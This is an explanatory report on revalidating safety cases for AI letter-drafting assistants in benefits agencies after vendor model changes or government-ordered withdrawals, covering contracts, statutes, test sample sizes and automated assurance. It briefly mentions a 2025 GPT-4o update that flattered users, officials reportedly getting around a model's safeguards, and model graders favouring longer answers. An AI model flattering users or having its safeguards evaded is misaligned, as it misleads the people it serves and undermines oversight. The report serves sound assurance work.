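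Weak enforcement may explain much of this. Oskrochi and colleagues found no central mechanism for monitoring compliance. They describe the standards as legal requirements, but according to NHS England, health bodies currently have to "have regard to" them, which leaves more room to depart from the standards than a duty to comply would. Parliament has since made binding information standards possible, for health bodies from July 2025 and for IT suppliers from February 2026. The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 don't use these powers, though revised versions probably will.

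A consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. NHS England plans to publish a summary of the responses and a proposed approach before it changes the standards. All 11 focus groups it held beforehand wanted to keep mandatory requirements and identified gaps, including AI governance. Model vendors are one likely gap, because DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and a firm that sells a general-purpose model to such a manufacturer may not count as one itself.

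### Statute or contract

Legislators can also require vendors to publish evidence instead of delivering it to customers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require frameworks and 72-hour incident reports from 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). A benefits agency could cite a published framework as evidence of how its vendor manages severe risks, and check whether the framework has changed since it signed the contract. The incident reports go to the authorities, and because the laws are mainly about catastrophes, a vendor would not have to report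 a model that misstates appeal deadlines.

The argument for statutory duties begins with the limits of contracts. Even where confidentiality is no obstacle, a buyer can ask only for information it knows it needs, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out. A small benefits office might not think to ask about a repetition penalty. A law can require every vendor to answer the same questions and can bind firms that have no contract with the deployer. It can also provide a remedy that doesn't depend on bargaining power. Under the AI Act, for example, an integrator can complain to the AI Office about a vendor that withholds the required documents.

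However, a law that applies to everyone will produce general information. The same paper gives the example of a vendor that documents its model's known biases but can't predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. National rules may also overlap or conflict, and foreign governments may object when a regulator imposes duties on their companies. Legislation is also slow. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and will apply its written-agreement rule more than three years later, whereas the GSA clause took about nine months from first draft to effect.

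A duty to monitor a product for problems can discourage a supplier from monitoring it closely, because a regulator could use the evidence against the supplier. The notice rule in the GSA clause creates the same incentive not to look. A law could reduce this incentive by also requiring suppliers to run specified tests.

A regulator can also take a middle course between statute and contract by requiring buyers to obtain certain terms from their suppliers. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority does this when banks outsource important work. The supplier must agree to disclose developments that could seriously affect its service, cooperate with the regulator and give auditors access. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* reports that suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial customers. Microsoft, which sells such services, funded the research, but the paper also argues for bringing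 AI suppliers within regulation, a conclusion unlikely to please Microsoft.

A similar rule could help benefits offices, because a vendor that can ignore one office would find it harder to refuse all of them. But organisations in the English health service are also supposed to buy only products with a manufacturer's safety case, and they evidently buy many without one. Banks may comply better because a financial regulator supervises them, while nobody centrally checks the hospitals. This explanation is tentative without comparable figures on how well banks comply.

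The law should probably require vendors to share facts that are the same for every customer, such as model versions, known faults, and the size and date of each safety test. The vendor can record these once, and individual offices shouldn't have to bargain for them. Evidence about a particular use is probably better handled by contract, which could give an office the right to run 500 benefit cases through the assembled assistant. In both cases, someone has to check that the evidence arrives.

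Until the postponed duties apply, an EU agency can write some of them into its next contract. The three items that a former provider must hand over are a reasonable starting list. The agency should also ask whether the vendor has signed the Code of Practice, and have the integrator request the Model Documentation Form and pass on what it is allowed to share. Before anyone uses the assistant to assess a claim, the agency should check whether the terms of use forbid high-risk uses, because if they do, it could lose the integrator's help.

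## Reopening the safety case after a change or withdrawal

Whether the agency learns of a change through a contract, a law or its own monitoring, somebody has to work out how the change affects the safety case. Revalidation means checking which claims still hold and producing new evidence for those that do not. One example is the benefits agency's case of 14 April, when the host replaced the model that the agency had tested in March.

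### From trigger to sign-off

1. **Trigger.** Someone opens a dated entry because of a supplier's notice, a difference that monitoring detected, an incident or a new use. In this case the integrator forwarded a notice.
2. **Comparison.** The agency sets the configuration record from March beside the current one and marks each line as same, different or unknown. Here the model version differs, and the prompts, filter and engine match.
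3. **Tracing.** The agency follows each changed line up to the claims whose evidence depends on it. The new model affects the claims about amounts, deadlines, appeal rights and personal details. It also affects the filter, which the integrator tuned on the old model's drafts.
4. **Decision.** The agency keeps, retests or suspends each affected use. It might retest deadlines while caseworkers check every date against the case file, and suspend letters in Polish because nobody has tried them on the new model.
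5. **New evidence.** The agency runs the tests on the assembled assistant and records the result for each letter.
6. **Sign-off.** A named owner signs the revised argument, with its remaining doubts and the events that would reopen it.

The owner should work for the agency and have the power to switch the assistant off. A manager who has promised to clear a backlog by May is a poor choice.

Tracing is easier if the agency knows what kind of change occurred. Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates changes in the service, in how people use it, and in how assessors judge it. A new model casts doubt on the old test results. If the office starts handling more disability cases, the old results may still be right for each type of letter, but the overall average is wrong. If a stricter grader takes over, the error rate can rise even though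 the letters haven't changed.

### When a supplier withholds its records

Different steps fail depending on which record is missing:

| Withheld record | Step that fails | What the agency can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the change | Trigger | Run a few known cases every day and look for differences |
| Version, engine or settings | Comparison | Mark the line "unknown" and treat it as changed |
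| Hidden prompts or filter rules | Tracing | Retest whole letters, since it cannot tell which claims are safe |
| Other customers' fault reports | Decision | Suspend sooner, because it cannot judge how common the fault is |
| The vendor's test results | New evidence | Run its own tests, which will miss some rare faults |

Of these, a gap in the comparison creates the most work. If the host confirms that it changed only the engine's caching, the agency might rerun a small set of cases. If the host confirms only that it made "improvements", every claim that depends on the host is in doubt and the agency has to retest them all. The owner can record the gap and sign anyway, but would then be accepting a risk without any new evidence.

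### The Boeing 737 MAX

A change can leave a safety assessment out of date even when one company makes the change and one regulator checks it. The larger engines on Boeing's 737 MAX changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In the safety assessment it gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing stated that MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

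In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the stabiliser to 2.5 degrees, about half of the full nose-down range. Boeing also removed a g-force condition for activation, so one faulty sensor could now trigger MCAS. The software could activate again after the pilots had corrected it. The safety assessment held by the FAA still gave the old limit.

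The US transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA issued a warning to pilots and let the fleet keep flying. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people, and regulators grounded the fleet.

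Boeing knew about the change, so it had a trigger to reopen the safety case, but nobody compared 2.5 with 0.6 or traced which conclusions had relied on the smaller number. The decision to keep flying after the first crash was also a failure. A benefits office faces much lower stakes, but it could make the same mistake if its technical staff learn of a new model from a changelog that the owner of the safety case never reads.

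### How many test cases are enough

Once the agency has decided to retest, it needs to know how many letters to check. Suppose it wants to show that a certain failure happens in fewer than a share p of letters. If the true rate were exactly p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent letters would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

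| Failure rate to rule out | Letters needed, with no failures | Grading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | 119 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |

The first row matches the 2.5% limit in Xingyu Zhao's invented example of a customer support assistant. The other rows give more realistic targets for serious errors at an office that sends 1,000 letters a day.

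The GSA clause sets a target of 15 days of side-by-side access for a minor version and 30 for a major one, though an agency may get less when a third party controls the retirement. Fifteen calendar days contain about 10 or 11 working days. At seven hours a day each, three or four people would need the full 15 days to complete 250 hours of grading, and two people would need most of the 30. For 2,500 hours, the agency would need about 34 graders over 15 days or 17 over 30, more than most benefits offices could spare.

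These figures also assume that no letter in the sample fails. If one does, the agency would need a total of about 4,740 letters with no second failure to support the 1 in 1,000 claim. It should decide before the test whether it will extend the sample after a failure. If the integrator fixes the fault instead, the assistant has changed and the agency has to restart the count.

Some claims cannot pass an honest test. The old model gave a wrong deadline in 8 of 500 drafts, or 1.6%, so it would not have met a target of fewer than 1 in 1,000. That target makes sense for a rarer failure, such as a draft that reveals another claimant's address, or for errors that remain after a caseworker has corrected the letters.

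### The assumptions behind the count

The calculation depends on the test letters resembling the ones the office will send. Difficult cases are good for finding faults, but Xingyu Zhao distinguishes finding faults from estimating how often they occur in use. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the faults were so obscure that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing just one that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. After an update, the agency should therefore run its difficult cases first, to find new faults quickly, and then draw a random sample of recent cases to estimate how often faults occur.

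Testers should also give the model the sample in the form that caseworkers use. Xingyu Zhao describes research in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, by up to 76 percentage points. Newer models are probably less sensitive to format, but a tester who pastes in tidy summaries of case files is still testing a different task from the one caseworkers give the model.

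Tests can be less independent than they appear. Suppose the agency makes 3,000 test letters by drafting ten from each of 300 case files. Letters from the same file share its unusual features, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.2, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 3,000 letters provide about as much evidence as 1,070 independent ones. They could then rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 360, rather than 1 in 1,000. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

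The assistant must also stay the same throughout the test. If a router sends half the letters to another host, the agency has two smaller samples instead of one.

### What automated grading changes

A language model can grade 3,000 letters overnight, but it will miss some failures. If it misses a share m of them, a clean result rules out only failures that the grader would have caught, and the formula becomes:

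n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p × (1 − m))

To estimate m, the agency could plant errors in 200 letters. If the grader finds 170, it has missed 15%, but its true miss rate could plausibly be about 20%. With m = 0.2, the agency needs 3,744 clean letters to rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and 37,446 to rule out 1 in 10,000.

Staff would still spend much less time. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of good letters, staff would check about 37 letters in the smaller test, which would take three hours. Preparing the planted errors might take another 17 hours. In the larger test, checking would take about 31 hours. Either test would fit into 15 days, but the agency would need thousands of suitable case files and enough access to the new model to draft all the letters.

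The confidence is lower than it looks because the limit on the miss rate is uncertain. If the agency allows 5% doubt for that limit and 5% for the test, the doubts add up to 10%. Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. Xingyu Zhao notes that model judges can favour longer answers, and that agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share. For amounts and dates, a simple program that compares the draft with the case-management system may be more reliable than a person or a model.

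### What the old version's record is worth

Starting from nothing seems wasteful when the old model drafted letters for a year without serious trouble. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how much an old system's good record can contribute to assessing a replacement that is supposed to be better.

Their method needs two judgements. In their example, an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse than the old. Both are true together with a probability of at least 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89. To be cautious, the method assumes that the new system otherwise fails every time. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure rate is therefore:

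1 − 0.89 × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.11, or 11%

Clean tests then make the worst possibilities less believable, since a system that always fails could not pass even one. The middle column below comes from the study. The right-hand column applies the same formulas to an assessor who thinks the new version is as likely to be worse as not:

| Clean tests of the new version | 90% sure it is no worse | 50% sure it is no worse |
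|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 51% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.129% |

Prior confidence matters a lot after ten tests but very little after 1,000, so an agency that can run enough tests has little reason to argue about how much better the vendor's new model ought to be. These figures are expected failure rates, and they don't provide the 95% assurance that requires 2,995 cases. They also can't fall below 0.1%, however many tests succeed, because the assessor never expressed a belief that the old system was better than that.

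Evidence from an old system does not always reduce the testing its replacement needs. Littlewood and colleagues compare their method with a conventional calculation, which required about 40,000 failure-free tests for a failure rate of about 1 in 8,800 at 99% confidence. Their method required 100,000 when the assessor was 90% sure that the new system was no worse than the old one, even with a detailed estimate of the old system's reliability. The two methods measure slightly different things, but modest doubt about the replacement can evidently cancel the benefit of the old evidence.

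They also warn against taking the old system's estimated reliability as the starting point and then counting clean tests of the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. This sounds cautious but gives too optimistic a result, because the new version may have improved only where the old one would have been terrible, leaving faults rare enough for the tests to miss but common enough to matter. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, extended the analysis to other arguments of this kind and found that formalising them can raise confidence substantially, but does not always.

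The 2020 study describes its numbers as arbitrary, and it was written with specially built systems such as nuclear shutdown software in mind. It is harder to judge whether a new version of a language model is "no worse" than the old one. The April update corrected six wrong deadlines but introduced 11 others, and a vendor's claim of general improvement is weak evidence about either kind of change. The agency could be 90% sure that a new version was no worse if the vendor had only fixed a known bug, but it would struggle to justify more than 50% confidence in a new generation of model.

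The same reasoning applies when the software is unchanged but its surroundings change. Littlewood and colleagues mention the guidance equipment from the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane 5, mistakenly believing that the new rocket would place no greater demands on it. An agency that starts using a well-tested letter assistant for appeals is also assuming that the new use will be no more demanding.

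### Models withdrawn by government order

In 2026 the US government twice cut off customers from models that had not reached their retirement dates. In the first case, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic refused because it wanted to keep its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Pentagon declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March and three days later ordered it removed from the department's systems within 180 days. The government also ordered other federal agencies to cut ties with the company.

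*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down the wider campaign, including the order to other agencies, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) quotes a description of the government's actions as "illegal and baseless". A month later, an appeals court ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could exclude Claude under a separate procurement law. According to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the majority held that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing certain military functions. The ruling therefore treated a vendor's ability to change a model after the sale, which is usually a problem for the buyer's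 evidence, as a reason to ban the product.

The second withdrawal was much faster. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Anthropic took both models offline (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*). Officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The department lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

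Neither order made any test result false. If the benefits agency had shown that a Claude model wrote accurate letters, that finding would still be true, but the agency could no longer use the model. The finding would also provide little evidence about a replacement from another vendor, because the agency would have no particular reason to think the new model was at least as accurate. Press coverage focused on the legal fight, and there seems to be no public account of how any agency checked its replacement.

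The effects could spread beyond the organisations that the orders named. After the appeals ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that government contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). An integrator that also sells to the Pentagon might maintain only a single version of its product, without Claude. A benefits office using that product would then lose its tested model because of an order that didn't apply to it.

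A 180-day deadline leaves time for even the 2,995-case test. If an order takes effect at once, the agency can no longer choose whether to keep, retest or suspend the model, so it needs to decide in advance what to use instead. The safest fallback is to have enough caseworkers who can still write letters themselves. A second model is quicker, but only if the agency already has a current safety case for it, which might mean running the test set through both models every few months. The agency should also store the old model's drafts, since it can't generate more for comparison after access ends.

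The return of a withdrawn model is also a trigger for reopening the safety case. The reported problem with Fable 5 concerned its safeguards, so before relying on tests from June, a customer in July had good reason to ask whether Anthropic had changed the filters.

### Safety cases that update themselves

Because models change often, several researchers want the safety case to change with them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and presents a set of reusable argument patterns. One pattern starts with the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U" and supports it with a formal procedure for changes and rollbacks, test results no worse than the previous version's, live indicators within preset limits, and a record of who approved the revised case.

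The pattern gives an agency a sensible outline, but its requirement of "no statistically significant degradation" needs tightening, because an update can almost always meet it if the test is small. The April update passes because chance could easily explain a rise from 8 wrong deadlines to 13. A stricter approach, which Lee and colleagues use elsewhere in the same work, sets the largest acceptable worsening in advance and requires the data to rule out anything bigger. On the agency's 500 cases, the estimated worsening is 1 percentage point, with an upper 95% limit of about 2.4. If the agency had set the largest acceptable worsening at 1 point, the update would fail until more tests narrowed the range.

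Xiaofei Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* goes further and automates the decision. It turns each safety claim into a machine-readable record with six parts: the property, a description, the measure, the result, the conditions and the evidence, which includes a hash of the exact file tested. Rules then combine the records. For example, if two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, a cautious rule gives the pair 0.6. Before each release, software compares the results with a policy and returns "go" or "no go", a decision a person would have made in older practice.

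For the benefits agency, the link to a hash is the most useful part. If the integrator ran an open model, the hash linked to the March result would not match the hash of the new weights, and the system could block the release within seconds. For a closed model, the check would depend on whatever version label the host returns.

Combining scores is less convincing because taking the lower of two scores is cautious only if the parts don't interfere with each other. The assistant's model and filter can interfere with each other over the sentence about appeals.

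An automated safety case also updates only what someone has chosen to measure. The GPT-4o update that flattered users in 2025 would have received a "go", because no launch test measured sycophancy. Lee and colleagues' own case study has a related weakness. They let GPT-4o replace one of two human reviewers of government tenders and tested this on 200 synthetic cases. The reviewers' inconsistency was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% without it, which they count as evidence of safety. But they had no correct scores to compare against, so an AI and a person who overlooked the same flaw would look perfectly consistent.

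Dykstra warns against treating passed tests as evidence of properties they don't cover. He proposes that organisations keep a register of unknowns, with an owner for each, and that whoever makes a change should not also control the tests used to approve it. Auditors could check the arrangement by deliberately changing something, such as editing a prompt or cutting off a data feed, and seeing whether the right claims lose their support. An agency could ask its integrator to do this once a year without warning the staff who maintain the safety case.

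Automation seems much safer for withdrawing confidence in a safety claim than for granting it. A program can mark a claim as unsupported because the version has changed, and if the program is wrong, the agency loses a few hours. To approve a release, the program would need tests for everything that matters, which nobody has. The agency could let software reopen the safety case but have the named owner close it.

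### Reports from the field

Caseworkers' daily corrections to draft letters can trigger a revalidation and help to complete it. Complaints reveal errors more slowly. Suppose that after the April update, 26 of 1,000 drafts a day contain a wrong deadline, caseworkers correct 90% of these, and one in 20 claimants who receive an uncorrected letter complains. The agency's records would show about 23 corrections a day, up from 14 before the update, but only about one complaint every eight days. An agency that logs corrections by type could see the change within a week or two.

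Corrections still undercount errors. Xingyu Zhao describes a study of several model families in which people overlooked some wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions. In the same study, newer versions avoided fewer questions but gave more plausible wrong answers. If a new model makes subtler mistakes, the number of corrections could fall while more errors reach claimants. A second caseworker should therefore recheck a random sample of approved letters.

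Live cases can also provide representative tests. During a changeover, the integrator could run the new model in the background on the day's cases while caseworkers keep using the old one. Three days would produce about 3,000 new drafts, and a program could compare their dates and amounts with those in the letters caseworkers sent. Nobody would receive a letter drafted by the new model during the test, but the agency would have to pay for two models and make sure that privacy rules allow the second use of the files.

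To help anyone outside the office, the evidence has to travel back up the chain. A useful incident report to the integrator would contain:

- the time, endpoint and version code of the faulty draft
- what was wrong and who noticed
- how many letters the agency checked, and how many had the same fault
- an invented case that reproduces the fault

The number of letters checked matters because 12 wrong deadlines in 200 is an emergency, while 12 in 20,000 may be the usual rate. The invented case lets the host and vendor investigate without seeing a real claimant's file. Each can also run it with and without its own prompt or filter to help find the cause.

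A vendor that receives a fault report can check whether its other customers have the same fault and warn everyone who uses that version. But the vendor has commercial reasons to stay quiet, and some customers will not report faults that embarrass them. An agency could make reporting easier by agreeing with the integrator on a contact and a form before anything goes wrong, and by asking for a reply that names the affected versions.

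The agency should remove every reported case from its own test set, since the vendor may train later models on those cases. It should also keep other cases that it never shares outside its tests.
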